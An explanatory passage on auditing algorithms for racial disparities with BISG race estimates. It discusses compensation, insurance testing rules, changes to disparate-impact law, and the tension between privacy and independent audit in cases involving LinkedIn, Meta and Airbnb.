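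Group 1 fares worse under the model, since its members have more than twice their neighbours' false positive rate. But only 80 of the 150 flags in South (53%) are excess, and the data don't show which 80. Knowing everyone's race would remove 14 people from the list and leave the other 136 indistinguishable. To find out whether group membership caused a particular flag, somebody would have to examine how the model produced it.

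Before paying compensation, the regulator can ask borrowers to confirm their race. It may still not know which of them were harmed, or by how much, so it can pay every confirmed member of the group an average amount. Some people will then receive money for a harm they did not suffer, and others will receive too little, but the payments can still be right for the group as a whole if the estimated gap is right.

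### Insurance rules and disparate impact

Insurance regulators have since taken up the same methods. Colorado's draft testing rule under a 2021 law, SB21-169, proposed regressions on race assigned by BIFSG. Xin and colleagues also discuss New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 and describe a broader trend of regulators letting insurers infer membership of a protected group by accepted statistical methods when they have no direct data. Naming BIFSG in a rule makes insurers' results easier to compare, but it also builds the method's errors into every insurer's test. If a rule accepts any recognised method, an insurer can choose the one that gives the smallest gap.

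The federal legal basis for cases like Ally has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B, which opponents are challenging in court, removed the effects test. A gap estimated with BISG is a difference in averages, which can support a disparate-impact case but rarely proves disparate treatment by itself.

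The amendments to Regulation B apply only to credit discrimination law. The Meta case arose under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that this act allows disparate-impact claims. State insurance rules have their own legal basis. A company could therefore face little federal pressure to measure gaps in its car loans while a state regulator requires similar tests of its life insurance.

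### Estimating race without asking

Badrinarayanan and colleagues argue that without estimating race, LinkedIn could not check how its models treat the great majority of US members, who have not stated theirs. Austin argues that Meta cannot wait for agreement on the best method when housing, jobs and credit are at stake. Airbnb has another reason not to rely on asking guests their race, because it is studying how hosts respond to the race they perceive.

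One objection is that most of the people included in these audits never agreed to take part. LinkedIn members and Airbnb's US hosts and guests can opt out, but that protects only those who know about the option. Someone who leaves a survey question about race blank may reasonably believe that they have already refused.

Requiring people to opt in would solve that problem but make the measured error rates much less reliable. Suppose the true false positive rate is 13%. If 5% of the people counted opt out, the rate among those who remain must be between 8.4% and 13.7%, however unusual the missing people are. If only 6% opt in, the rate among them could be anything from 0% to 100%. Real samples will seldom be that extreme, but the auditor cannot rule it out.

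LinkedIn distinguished between estimating a probability and assigning a race. It considered inferring members' groups from the affiliations they express on the site, but rejected the idea partly because it did not want to label anyone. There is little difference between estimating and labeling when a probability is 0.99, which is one reason for the cap. Meta's cut-off sorts people into groups during the calculation, although Guidehouse confirms that the company keeps neither stated nor estimated race in its user database.

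Some critics object mainly to what the estimates leave out. Villeneuve and Andrus, cited by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, argued in a 2021 paper for the non-profit Partnership on AI that BISG's categories are too narrow to reveal groups with distinct disadvantages. Ebadolahi wants platforms to cover more kinds of discrimination, including by disability and national origin, and to release enough data for independent audits.

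That last demand conflicts with the privacy measures. LinkedIn deletes its member-level data after each audit, so an outsider could not later repeat the calculation with different probabilities or a different estimator. Even with the backing of a court settlement, Guidehouse received only totals for each ad. It could recalculate Meta's coverage from those totals, but it had to make up a set of users to study the effect of the BISG cut-off.
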